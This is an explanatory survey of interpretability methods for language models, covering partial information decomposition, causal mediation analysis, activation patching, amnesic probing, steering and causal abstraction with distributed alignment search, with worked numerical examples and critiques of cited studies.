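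Let X₁ and X₂ be independent coin flips, and let the target be the pair of results. Intuitively, each source contributes one unique bit. But each source narrows the four possible outcomes to two, so Williams and Beer's formula gives 1 bit of redundancy, 1 bit of synergy and no unique information. The formula compares how much information the sources give about each outcome, not whether they give the same information. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) was an early objection to the formula and proposed a geometric alternative.

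A definition that Nils Bertschinger and colleagues published in 2014 gives the intuitive answer for the coins. It considers every joint distribution Q that preserves each source's own relationship to the target, and takes the lowest conditional mutual information as the unique part:

Unq₁ = min over Q of I_Q(Y; X₁ | X₂)

However, *Reconsidering unique information* (Rauh, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2014) showed that this definition cannot be extended to a full decomposition for more than two sources without making some parts negative. Riedl and Rosas conclude that no definition is best for every purpose, because some of the properties researchers want are incompatible.

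Much of the work on neural networks uses a simpler rule, which sets redundancy to the smaller of the two sources' mutual information:

Red = min[ I(Y; X₁), I(Y; X₂) ]

Riedl and Rosas describe this as an upper bound on redundancy. The three identities imply that Syn = I(Y; X₁, X₂) − I(Y; X₁) − I(Y; X₂) + Red, so the rule also gives the largest possible estimate of synergy.

### The synergistic-core study

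In January 2026, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, applied the decomposition to attention heads in Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Give the model a prompt and let it write 100 tokens. There were ten prompts in each of six categories, from correcting grammar to writing emotional dialogue.
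2. At each token, reduce each head's output vector to its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Each head then has a series of 100 numbers per prompt.
3. For every pair of heads, measure how much their two current values tell about their two next values.
4. Split this quantity into parts. With two sources and two targets, there are 4 × 4 = 16 parts. Keep the information that is synergistic at both moments and the information that is redundant at both.
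5. Average the two scores over all prompts and all pairs that include a given head. Rank the heads by synergy and by redundancy, then subtract the second rank from the first.

In a model with 100 heads, a head ranked 90th from the bottom for synergy and 20th from the bottom for redundancy would score 90 − 20 = 70.

Heads in the middle layers had the highest scores, while heads in early and late layers were mostly redundant. The experts in DeepSeek V2 Lite, feed-forward blocks of which the model uses only a few for each token, showed the same pattern. In Pythia-1B, the pattern was absent at the earliest training steps and emerged gradually, so the network's design does not produce it without training. This fits the earlier finding in *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks* that synergy increases as networks learn several different tasks.

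Disabling heads one by one, starting with the most synergistic, changed the models' next-token probabilities more than disabling them in random order. The researchers also added random noise to the weights of a quarter of the heads and tested the models on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. Accuracy fell most when they added noise to the most synergistic quarter, less for a random quarter, and least for the most redundant quarter.

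In a final experiment, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues trained only half the heads of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, with five runs per condition. With reinforcement learning, training the synergistic half gave higher accuracy on MATH than training a random half (Hedges' g of about 1.4) or the redundant half (about 5.0). Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the spread between runs, so a value of 5 means that the two sets of runs hardly overlapped, but the gain in accuracy may still be small. With supervised training on worked solutions, there was no significant difference. They infer that synergy matters for generalisation but not for memorisation, but one small model and one subject are limited evidence for such a broad claim.

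The method comes from brain research. *A synergistic core for human brain evolution and cognition*, a 2022 imaging study, found mostly redundant interactions in regions for sensation and movement, and mostly synergistic ones in networks that support complex thought. It also found that human brains relied more on synergy than those of other primates. *A synergistic workspace for human consciousness revealed by Integrated Information Decomposition* (Luppi, Mediano and colleagues, 2024) extended this work to consciousness. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues compare a model's early and late layers to the brain's sensory and motor regions. They also report that, in both models and brains, synergistic links connect the whole network efficiently, while redundant links form separate clusters. Since they took their scoring method from the brain study, the method itself could explain part of the resemblance.

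### What the head scores measure

The simple rule for redundancy can report synergy between heads that do not interact. Suppose that each of two such heads gives 0.3 bits of information about its own next value and none about the other's, so that together they give 0.6 bits about the next pair of values. The version of the rule for two moments in time gives 0.6 bits of lasting synergy and no lasting redundancy, while the other fourteen parts, four of them negative, cancel out. A high score may therefore mean only that a head's activity is steady and unrelated to that of other heads. This would also explain the results of disabling heads, because other heads can replace one that duplicates them but not one that varies independently.

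In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) applied the same rule to five models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and also found the highest scores in the middle layers. But when they scored only the feed-forward parts, synergy rose gradually towards the later middle layers, so the location of the core depends on which components researchers include.

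Zhang and colleagues also tested the middle layers without synergy scores. They wrote sequences that followed the same rule in different words, such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil", and trained probes to recognise the rule from what each layer added to the residual stream. Probes trained on one vocabulary worked best on the other when applied to the middle layers. This is better evidence that those layers represent abstract patterns, because the two vocabularies share no words. Zhang and colleagues do not claim that language models and brains are biologically equivalent.

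Measuring only the length of a head's output discards most of the information in it. For example, a head could add one vector for a plural subject and the negative of that vector for a singular one. The two vectors have the same length, so the time series would not distinguish singular from plural. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that a single value cannot capture what a head encodes.

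Scoring only pairs can also miss synergy entirely. Suppose a target is 1 only when an odd number of three random bits are 1. Any two of the bits give no information about the target, but all three determine it. A full decomposition has 18 parts for three sources and more than 5 × 10²² for eight, and Riedl and Rosas consider it intractable for six or more sources. Simpler summaries exist for larger groups. *Multivariate information theory uncovers synergistic subsystems of the human cerebral cortex* used one that measures only the balance between redundancy and synergy, and found synergistic groups of brain regions that standard pairwise analysis had missed.

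Larger groups and richer descriptions of each head also require more data. Bouchaffra (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, recorded which tokens each head attended to most on 500 mathematics problems, and reported redundancy in every group of three heads tested. In BERT's first layer, nearly every pair of heads had a mutual information of about 6.215 nats, which is the natural logarithm of 500. Two heads would have this value if each head's record were different for every problem. One head's record would then be enough to determine the problem, and therefore every other head's record, even if the heads were unrelated. Groups of three would look redundant for the same reason, so the reported redundancy is little evidence against synergy.

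### Reasoning steps and claims of emergence

In *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, Halder, Zhang and Dutta (2026) look for repetition in models' written reasoning. They treat the current step and all the steps before it as the two sources, and the final answer as the target. A step counts as repetitive if its redundant information exceeds both its unique and its synergistic information by a set factor. On a benchmark with labelled steps, the method identified redundancy with 61.9% accuracy, compared with 51.6% for a measure of textual similarity and 48.4% for a measure of information gain.

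To provide enough data for one problem, a model wrote up to 50 versions of it with different numbers. Each step and answer was then converted into a vector, and the vectors were sorted into ten clusters. Three variables with ten values each have 1,000 possible combinations, far more than 50 examples can cover, so the estimates are rough.

The number of repetitive steps in a solution also correlated with the solution's length, at 0.73 to 0.95 on one set of problems. Part of this correlation is automatic, since longer solutions usually have more steps to count. The fine-tuning test has the same problem. Models trained on solutions with fewer repetitive steps wrote shorter answers, but those training solutions were probably shorter to begin with.

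Riedl and Rosas want to use the decomposition to settle when a system is more than the sum of its parts. They propose that behaviour is emergent only if the parts carry synergistic information about a relevant outcome. One practical test compares how well a property V of the whole system predicts its own future with how well the separate parts predict it:

Ψ = I(V now; V later) − Σ I(part k now; V later)

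A positive Ψ indicates synergy under any definition of redundancy, but a negative Ψ does not rule synergy out, because the sum counts redundant information several times.

In an experiment by Riedl, ten language-model agents each proposed a number, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents learned only whether the total was too high or too low. The emergence criterion Ψ, computed with the group's error as V, was significantly above zero. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but their interaction did (p = 0.014), which suggests that the agents had to share a goal and also play different roles. However, a positive Ψ is a weak definition of emergence, since a single exclusive-or gate satisfies it.

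### Measuring plans inside a model

In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) compress many components into one variable, which avoids decomposing information among them. They trained small GPT-style models and then a separate network that assigns a whole block of activations to one of a fixed number of codes. They counted how often two codes occur together to estimate the mutual information between the model's processing of a prompt and its internal state at later tokens.

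On text from an artificial grammar, this information fell to about a fifth of its initial value by the tenth generated token, but on a task of finding a path through a graph, it stayed high for later steps. For short paths, the prompt codes carried more information about the second intermediate point than about the first, as if the model worked backwards from the goal.

Each graph had two correct paths and one decoy, which shared no intermediate points. When a model had found one correct path, its prompt codes carried more information about the other correct path than about the decoy. The ratio between these amounts was 7.60 for short paths and 1.45 for long ones in models trained in the usual way, and 6.29 and 1.82 in models trained to predict several tokens at once. The absolute amounts mean little because they depend on the number of codes and on what the compression discards, so Ustaomeroglu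 and colleagues compare values only within an experiment. The ratios show that information about an unused solution is present, but a model could retain this information without considering that solution before it answers.

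## Changing activations to find what causes an output

Researchers test whether a network uses the information in its activations by changing the activations and recording what happens to the output. The definitions for these experiments come from mediation analysis, which medical and social scientists use to study how a treatment works.

### Direct and indirect effects

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) describes a drug that gives patients headaches. Patients with headaches tend to take aspirin, which may also affect the disease. The drug therefore acts on the disease both directly and through aspirin, the mediator. An ordinary trial measures both effects together, but a manufacturer who wants to eliminate the headaches needs to know how well the drug would work without the extra aspirin.

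Let Y(x, z) be a patient's outcome with treatment x and aspirin dose z, where x is 1 with the drug and 0 without it. Let Z(x) be the dose that the patient would take under treatment x. Then:

total effect = Y(1, Z(1)) − Y(0, Z(0))

direct effect = Y(1, Z(0)) − Y(0, Z(0))

indirect effect = Y(0, Z(1)) − Y(0, Z(0))

For the direct effect, the patient takes the drug but only as much aspirin as they would take without it. For the indirect effect, the patient doesn't take the drug but takes as much aspirin as they would if they had.

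The direct and indirect effects don't always add up to the total effect. Suppose a drug works only in combination with aspirin, aspirin does nothing alone, and a patient takes aspirin only when on the drug. The drug cures this patient, yet both effects are zero, because the direct effect is measured without the aspirin and the indirect effect without the drug. The two do add up to the total if researchers measure the indirect effect with the drug present, as *On Partial Identification of the Pure Direct Effect* (2015) defines it.

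No patient goes through the illness both with and without the drug, so researchers must estimate Y(1, Z(0)) under assumptions. *Sharp sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator-outcome confounding* (2016) lists four. Three rule out unmeasured confounders between treatment, mediator and outcome. The fourth relates a patient's outcome in one hypothetical situation to the same patient's dose in another, so no experiment can check it directly. Researchers studying a network need none of these assumptions, because they can copy the mediator's value from one run to another.

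### From "nurse" to "man"

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) used this method to study gender bias. In its main example, the prompt is "The nurse said that" and the outcome is a ratio of probabilities, y = P(he) / P(she). The treatment replaces "nurse" with "man", and the mediator is a neuron (a single number in a layer's vector) or an attention head.

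After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the probabilities were 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. Vig and colleagues define each effect as a proportional change:

total effect = y(man) / y(nurse) − 1 = 13.1 / 0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6

direct effect = y(man, with the neuron's value from "nurse") / y(nurse) − 1

indirect effect = y(nurse, with the neuron's value from "man") / y(nurse) − 1

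To measure the indirect effect, they ran the "man" prompt, saved the neuron's value at that word, and then ran the "nurse" prompt with the neuron set to the saved value. If this raised the ratio from 0.14 to 0.21, for example, the neuron's indirect effect would be 0.5.

The neuron experiments combined 17 sentence beginnings with 169 professions. For attention heads, Vig and colleagues took sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she" from two existing datasets. They changed "she" to "he" and compared the continuations "was screaming", which suggests that the pronoun refers to the farmer, and "was caring", which suggests that it refers to the nurse. The main models were five versions of GPT-2 with 82 million to 1.5 billion parameters.

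On the professions, the average total effect was between 97 and 225, compared with 0.12 for a GPT-2 with random weights, so the bias came from training. In the smallest standard GPT-2, altering 10 of the 144 heads had as much effect as altering all of them, and altering 4% of the neurons had as much effect as altering every neuron. Vig and colleagues conclude that the bias is concentrated in a small part of the network. But many of the other heads and neurons reduced the effect, so a few components can match the total even if the rest also matter. More than half of the selected neurons were in the word vectors and the first layer, where the network has done little more than encode the changed word.

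They also conclude that neurons amplify one another. In the same model, the neurons' separate indirect effects added up to 4.0, while altering all neurons together had an effect of 112.3. The outcome measure could produce much of this gap. If ten neurons each multiply the ratio by 1.5, each has an effect of 0.5 and the sum is 5, but together they multiply the ratio by about 57.7, for an effect of 56.7. Their contributions to the logarithm of the ratio add up, so these neurons don't interact in any interesting sense. Vig and colleagues report that their results held under other measures, but measuring the change in the log ratio would test for interaction most directly. For heads, whose effects were far smaller, the separate effects nearly added up to the joint one.

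The pattern was less consistent in models that fill in missing words. In the large version of BERT, the effect looked concentrated or spread out depending on how Vig and colleagues scored continuations of several tokens.

### Subject–verb agreement

Finlayson and colleagues applied the same definitions to subject-verb agreement. They switched the subject between singular and plural, as in "athlete" and "athletes", and measured the ratio between the probabilities of the two verb forms. They tested 300 prompts for each of six structures, including some where the verb came right after the subject and others where adverbs or a phrase with another noun came between them, as in "The mother behind the cars approves".

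When the verb came right after the subject, the total effects in GPT-2 ranged from about 1,000 to 5,000. They were higher when adverbs separated the subject and verb, perhaps because an adverb signals that a verb is coming, and lower when another noun separated them. Larger models did not consistently have larger effects. The effects were far larger than those for gender bias, but the total effect is a ratio that becomes enormous when the wrong verb form has a probability near zero. Rocchetti and Ferrara (2024), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Large Language Models*, warn that such measures have no absolute scale, so researchers can rank effects but cannot say how much stronger one is than another across studies.

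The evidence for two mechanisms comes from the indirect effects of the top 5% of neurons in each layer. When the verb directly followed the subject, these effects grew towards the top layers. When anything separated them, even a single adverb, the effects peaked at the word vectors and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero at the top. In a network with random weights, the effects were close to zero in every layer except the lowest.

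The design of transformers may explain some of this difference. Suppose the altered neurons belong to the word that changes, as in the gender study. If the verb comes next, the network predicts it from the subject's own vector, so a change in the last layer affects the prediction directly. If other words intervene, a later attention head has to carry the change to the last word before the verb. No head comes after the last layer, so a change there can't affect the verb, whatever rule the network has learned. The two patterns show that the network moves the subject's number between words when it has to, but they are weaker evidence that it computes agreement in two different ways.

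Transformer-XL showed the same two patterns as GPT-2, while XLNet showed one pattern for all structures. Finlayson and colleagues attribute this to XLNet's training on many different word orders. XLNet also uses a different attention mask, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause.

The top neurons overlapped more between structures that linguists would consider similar, most clearly in layer 21 of GPT-2 Medium's 24 layers. However, Finlayson and colleagues compared the models at whichever layer best matched their linguistic predictions, which favours a good match. Attention heads gave no consistent results. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) still describes the sharing of heads between constructions as largely unexplored.

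### Activation patching

Activation patching is the general form of these experiments. A researcher runs a network on one prompt, saves some of its activations, and inserts them while the network processes another prompt. The researcher can patch a neuron, an attention head or a whole layer, and can use any measure of the output as the outcome. Measuring an indirect effect in the gender study is one example of activation patching.

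Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, explain the procedure with "The Eiffel Tower is in" as the original prompt and "The Colosseum is in" as the changed one:

1. Run the original prompt and save the activations.
2. Run the changed prompt and record the output.
3. Run the changed prompt again with one component's activation from step 1, and see how far the output moves from "Rome" back towards "Paris".

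They recommend measuring the logit difference, written LD, which is the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome" before the softmax:

share restored = (LD patched − LD changed) / (LD original − LD changed)

If the difference is 4 on the original prompt, −4 on the changed prompt and 2 after patching, then patching the component restores 6 of the 8 points lost, or 75%.

Patching original activations into the changed run, as here, is called denoising, and patching in the opposite direction is called noising. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, show that the two can give opposite results. Suppose a behaviour depends on components A and B:

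| The behaviour requires | Denoising A or B alone | Noising A or B alone |
|---|---|---|
| Both A and B | Does not restore it | Breaks it |
| Either A or B | Restores it | Does not break it |

Researchers who patch in only one direction can therefore miss both components. Denoising a late component alone may also restore the behaviour, because its saved activation already reflects the effects of all the earlier ones.

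Patching detects only what differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" identifies components that process the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the sentence identifies components that process the language. Neither comparison detects a component that does the same thing in both prompts, however important it is.

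#### How the details change the result

Some researchers change the prompt by adding random noise to the vectors of the key words instead of replacing the words. Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on 145 pairs of factual prompts, using GPT-2 XL. Earlier work with noise had located factual recall in the feed-forward parts of the early-middle layers. Zhang and Nanda found the same peak, around layer 16, when they added noise, but it almost disappeared when they replaced the words. Across their settings, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replaced words.

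The earlier work had also patched several neighbouring layers at once. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted inputs with noise and measured effects by probability, they found that the peak effect of patching layers together was 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the single-layer effects. The joint result therefore describes the group of layers and cannot be credited to the middle layer.

The choice of outcome measure also affects which components an experiment finds. After "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", GPT-2 small predicts "Mary", although two of its attention heads lower the score of the correct name. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary", the probability of the original answer averaged only 0.03. That probability could hardly fall further, so measuring it revealed only one of the two heads. Measuring the logit difference, which is the gap between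 the two names' scores, revealed both. This measure also ignores heads that raise the scores of all names equally.

### Removing a property

Patching replaces everything a component represents, including information that has nothing to do with the hypothesis. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, instead remove one property, such as part of speech, from a representation and measure how much worse the network predicts words. They train a linear probe for the property and delete the direction w that the probe relies on from every vector h:

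h′ = h − ((w · h) / (w · w)) w

The new vector has no component along w, so the probe can no longer use it. They then train another probe on the new vectors, delete its direction too, and repeat until no linear probe does noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. If the property has many labels, each round deletes several directions.

Deleting any directions could damage the network, so for comparison Elazar and colleagues deleted the same number of random ones. The table shows their results for BERT's last layer when the word to be predicted was hidden. All values except the number of directions are percentages.

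| Property | Most common label | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Words correct before | After deleting random directions | After deleting the property |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 11.4 | 71.2 | 820 | 57.0 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 13.2 | 78.3 | 675 | 57.0 | 24.7 | 6.0 |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 31.8 | 84.4 | 240 | 57.0 | 54.6 | 33.3 |
| Type of name | 86.1 | 90.7 | 95 | 57.7 | 56.9 | 48.4 |
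| Start of a phrase | 59.3 | 85.5 | 35 | 57.7 | 57.5 | 56.9 |
| End of a phrase | 58.5 | 83.2 | 52 | 57.7 | 57.3 | 56.2 |

The probe for the start of a phrase was 26 points more accurate than always guessing the most common label, but deleting the property lowered word accuracy by only 0.8 points. For types of name, the probe's advantage was less than 5 points, but deletion lowered word accuracy by 9.3 points. A property can therefore be easy to decode but hardly matter to the output. When BERT could see the word, deleting phrase boundaries slightly improved its predictions. Elazar and colleagues found practically no correlation between probe accuracy and importance in that setting, though six properties are too few to establish a general rule.

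The dependency row is uninformative because the deletions destroyed nearly the whole vector, and random deletions did equal damage. The results for part of speech are more convincing. Without the 12 types, BERT's accuracy fell from 78% to 4% on conjunctions, but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. In the sentences Elazar and colleagues inspected, "and" became "rotate" and "of" became "say". When they gave the network the correct part of speech again and retrained its output step, accuracy recovered fully, so the deletions had destroyed little else that it needed.

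Deleting a property from the last layer tests only whether the final prediction step uses it. When Elazar and colleagues deleted phrase boundaries from BERT's earlier layers, prediction accuracy fell most for deletions in the middle layers. BERT may use phrase boundaries in those layers and no longer rely on them in the final prediction step.

Deletion from early layers is limited because it removes only what a linear probe can find. With the word visible, deleting part of speech from any one of the first seven layers lowered the accuracy of probes on later layers by only 6 to 13 points. The later layers had recovered most of the information, so the network could still be using it even if the deletion had little effect on the output.

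### Readable directions that have no effect

Researchers can also add a probe's direction to the activations, a method called steering. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, tested how probing and steering develop at eight points in the training of six Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. From step 1,000, the first point tested, the probes had at least a 99% chance of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one. The models' own answers improved much later. In the largest model, the same measure for its answers rose from 52% to 91% over training.

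Steering had almost no effect. Xun added each probe's direction to the activations and compared the change in the answer with the changes from random directions of the same length. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training step, the change was within two standard deviations of those from random directions. Four of the other five results were negative, all in the first 2,000 steps, and the positive one disappeared by the next saved copy. With 48 tests, chance would put about two results outside this range, so five are weak evidence of an effect.

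Xun concludes that representations become readable before they become causal, but steering was still ineffective at the end of training. The experiment therefore shows that a representation can be readable when steering with it doesn't work, but not that steering starts to work later. Xun had fixed the analysis in advance, and the results for both hypotheses about when steering would become effective were indeterminate. A repetition on two OLMo-2 models was consistent with this, but Xun rated it as weak evidence because it included so few models.

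Two features of the study limit what it can show. The probes were almost perfect while the models' answers were little better than guesses, so the probes may have relied on the wording of the prompts, the kind of shortcut that Garg's floors are meant to detect. In the two largest models, random directions typically changed the answer by more than the largest steering effect in the study, so a small real effect would have gone unnoticed. Steering along a different direction in the same layer might still work.

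### Separating the probe from the model

Mediation analysis can also address the older question of whether a probe has learned its task from its training labels. *Latent Causal Probing* (Jin and Rinard, 2024) treats the language model as a mediator between the rules that produced its training text and the accuracy of the probe. Jin and Rinard trained the model on short programs that move a robot around a grid. The text gave the robot's actions and the first and last states of the grid, but never the states in between, which the probe had to predict.

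The rules of the grid affect the probe's accuracy in three ways. They shape the text that the model learns from, the labels that train the probe and the labels that test it. Only the first reveals anything about the model. Let acc(M, M′) be the accuracy when the model learned from rules M but the probe is trained and tested on labels from rules M′. The model's contribution is then an indirect effect:

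contribution = acc(M, M) − acc(M′, M)

Measuring the second term would require training another language model under the alternative rules M′. Jin and Rinard avoid this by choosing rules that satisfy acc(M, M′) ≥ acc(M′, M), together with a matching condition that covers the reverse comparison. It follows that

contribution ≥ acc(M, M) − acc(M, M′)

Computing the right-hand side requires only one language model and two probes. If the result is positive, the model must have contributed something. If the alternative rules swap the meanings of "turn left" and "turn right", the condition holds by symmetry, because the programs use all actions equally often and the two sets of rules are therefore mirror images.

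Jin and Rinard found evidence that the model had learned to represent the hidden states, including for action sequences it had not seen. Their test resembles Hewitt and Liang's use of random tags but has a precise causal interpretation. But it is hard to apply to ordinary language, because nobody knows how English text would change if, for example, "dog" were an adverb.

### Activations that the network never produces

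An intervention may push a network into a state that no real text would cause. The output could then change because the network is no longer working normally, not because the altered component usually matters. Setting activations to zero carries this risk, since zero has no special meaning for most components. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, warns users about this risk. Replacing an activation with its average over many texts is somewhat safer.

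Zhang and Nanda found signs of such a breakdown when they used random noise. GPT-2 small has attention heads, called name movers, that copy a name to the output. On normal prompts about John and Mary, these heads put 58% of their attention on the correct name. When the researchers added noise to the second "John", the heads put 26% on one name and 21% on the other. When they replaced the second "John" with "Mary", the heads kept their usual pattern with the names exchanged. Restoring the heads that normally guide the name movers recovered the whole logit difference after the replacement, but only 49% after the noise.

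For this reason, Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing words wherever possible. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Each activation now comes from a real sentence, but the patched run mixes activations from two sentences, and there may be no single text that produces that mixture. For example, the layers above a vector from "The man said that" may never have received it alongside activations from "The nurse said that".

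### Components that compensate

Disabling a component can also understate its contribution, because other components may compensate for the loss. When researchers disable a name mover head in GPT-2 small, other heads that normally contribute little begin to copy the name. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which these heads made up for about 70% of the lost contribution. If a head adds 2 to the logit difference and the others make up 1.4 when it is disabled, the difference falls by only 0.6.

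A model with backup heads can produce the right name using either the original heads or the backups, so noising one head at a time underestimates the contribution of each. Denoising can reveal both kinds of head, because it starts from a prompt on which neither produces the right name. Researchers can also disable a group of heads together, although the number of possible groups grows very quickly with the number of heads.

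Another response is path patching, which passes the altered activation to only one later component, or straight to the output, while everything else receives its original input. The backup heads' outputs then don't change, so the measured effect is the full 2. This is the head's direct effect. Its total effect, which includes the effect through the backup heads as mediators, is 0.6. Researchers need the direct effect to learn what the head contributes during normal operation, and the total effect to predict what would happen if they removed it from the network.

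## Locating a hypothesised variable inside a network

Patching an activation shows how much a component affects the output, but not what the component represents. If patching an attention head changes "is" to "are", the head might carry the subject's number, or it might carry the subject's identity and everything else about it. Causal abstraction is a stricter test, in which researchers state in advance what a component represents and what the output should be after every swap.

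*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) divides the method into three stages. First, the researcher writes a small causal model of the task, consisting of variables and a rule for calculating each one from those before it. The researcher then maps each variable to a place in the network. Finally, the researcher swaps values in both the causal model and the network and compares the outputs.

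Their example is a network that adds three digits. A person might add the first two and then the third, so the causal model has an intermediate sum S:

S = x + y

output = S + z

Suppose the hypothesis is that the network stores S at location L. The base input is (1, 2, 3) and the source input is (4, 5, 6). In the causal model, giving the base the value of S from the source changes the output from 6 to 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. In the network, the researcher patches the activations at L from (4, 5, 6) into the run on (1, 2, 3). This kind of activation patching is called an interchange intervention, and its result depends on what L holds:

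| What L contributes to the output | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| x + y | 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 |
| x only | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| The total of all three digits | 4 + 5 + 6 = 15 |
| Nothing | 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 |

One pair of inputs could give the right answer by luck. With digits from 0 to 9 there are 1,000 inputs, and so a million ordered pairs of base and source. If the network and the causal model agree on all of them, and on the equivalent swaps for z, the causal model is an abstraction of the network. Real networks seldom agree perfectly, so researchers report the interchange-intervention accuracy:

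accuracy = swaps where the two outputs agree / all swaps tested

Some swaps are uninformative. If the source is (2, 1, 6), S is 3 in both inputs and the output should stay at 6, so even a location that has no effect on the output would pass. High accuracy is therefore good evidence only if many of the swaps should change the output.

Geiger and colleagues applied the method to a BERT model that judged whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The sentences combined words such as "every", "no" and "not" in complicated ways. The causal model, drawn from work on logic in linguistics, first determines the relations between matching phrases and then combines them. BERT judged 88.5% of new pairs correctly, compared with 46.3% for an LSTM. Among 1,000 examples, the largest groups in which every swap gave the predicted answer were also much bigger for BERT than for the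 LSTM.

The same study shows how the method differs from probing. Probes could decode the relation between the two object phrases at nearly every location tested, even after a correction for selectivity, but swaps had the predicted effect at only a few. BERT matched the causal model on only some of the examples, so the explanation covers only those.

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) shows that three operations are enough to describe any such mapping from a network to a simpler model. The researcher ignores some of the network's variables, merges others into groups, and treats different values of a group as the same. In the addition example, all the neurons at L become one variable, and every pattern of activations there that stands for 9 becomes the value 9.

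### Why single neurons are often the wrong place

The first studies mapped each variable to its own set of neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show how this can fail even in a network with two neurons. The network receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only if both are 1. Its neurons rotate the inputs by 20 degrees:

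h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network's answer is "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8, which is correct for all four inputs. We can test a mapping from x₁ to the first neuron, which seems the natural choice, with (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. In the causal model, replacing the base's x₁ with the source's gives (1, 1), so the answer should be "true". In the network, the base has activations (−0.34, 0.94) and the source has (0.60, 1.28). Replacing the first neuron's activation in the same way gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, which is below 1.8, so the answer is "false".

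The network stores x₁ along a direction that involves both neurons. For the direction a = (0.94, 0.34), the dot product 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂ always equals x₁, apart from rounding. Training does not push a network to line up its variables with individual neurons, so a failed swap of neurons is weak evidence that a variable is absent.

### Distributed alignment search

Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method that Geiger and colleagues propose, learns the direction from examples. For a variable with two values, such as the subject's number, a single direction is enough:

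1. Choose a layer and a word, and collect pairs of inputs. The base might be "The author near the senators", which the model continues with "is", and the source "The authors near the senators", which it continues with "are".
2. Start with a random direction a of length 1.
3. Run the network on both inputs and save the vectors b (from the base) and s (from the source).
4. Run the base again with b replaced by b + (s·a − b·a)a. The product b·a is the position of b along the direction. The formula moves b to the position of s along a and leaves everything at right angles to a unchanged.
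5. Calculate the loss, −log P(output that the causal model predicts | base, after the swap). In this example the predicted output is "are".
6. Adjust a to reduce the loss, keeping the network's weights fixed, and repeat with many pairs.
7. Test the finished direction on pairs that played no part in the training.

In the two-neuron network, b·a is 0 and s·a is 1, so the new vector is (−0.34, 0.94) + (0.94, 0.34) = (0.60, 1.28). The sum is 1.88 and the answer is "true", as the causal model predicts.

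Variables with more values may need several directions. DAS then rotates both vectors, swaps a block of coordinates and rotates the result back, as *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes. In the original method, the researcher must choose the block's size. A later version in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns the size during training.

Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a task that psychologists use to study reasoning about relations. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. They hypothesised that a small network first decides whether each pair matches and then compares the two decisions. In the first layer, which had 16 neurons, DAS reached 100% accuracy. The best mapping found by searching over groups of neurons reached 60%, where guessing gives 50%. These accuracies were measured on the pairs used to train the mapping,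 so they may be somewhat too high.

Even perfect accuracy does not always show what the network stores. In a BERT model that judged whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal", DAS found a set of directions that behaved exactly like this relation. A second search inside those directions identified the two words with 97% to 98% accuracy, so the network had stored both words together and may not have computed the relation yet. In the task with pairs of objects, the equivalent search for the first object did no better than guessing, so that network had stored the relation itself.

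#### The log-odds score

Interchange-intervention accuracy records only whether the output is right. The log-odds score also measures how far a swap moves the probabilities. Let y_b be the expected next word for the base and y_s the expected next word for the source, and let P* be the probability after the swap:

score = log [ P(y_b | b) / P(y_s | b) × P*(y_s | b, s) / P*(y_b | b, s) ]

In this formula, b and s stand for the two inputs. Suppose the model gives "is" a probability of 0.8 and "are" 0.1 before the swap, then 0.1 and 0.4 after it. With natural logarithms, the score is log(8 × 4) ≈ 3.5. A score of 0 means the swap did not change the odds. The score can be positive even if the more probable word stays the same. For example, if "is" goes from eight times as probable as "are" to twice as probable, the score is about 1.4.

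### CausalGym

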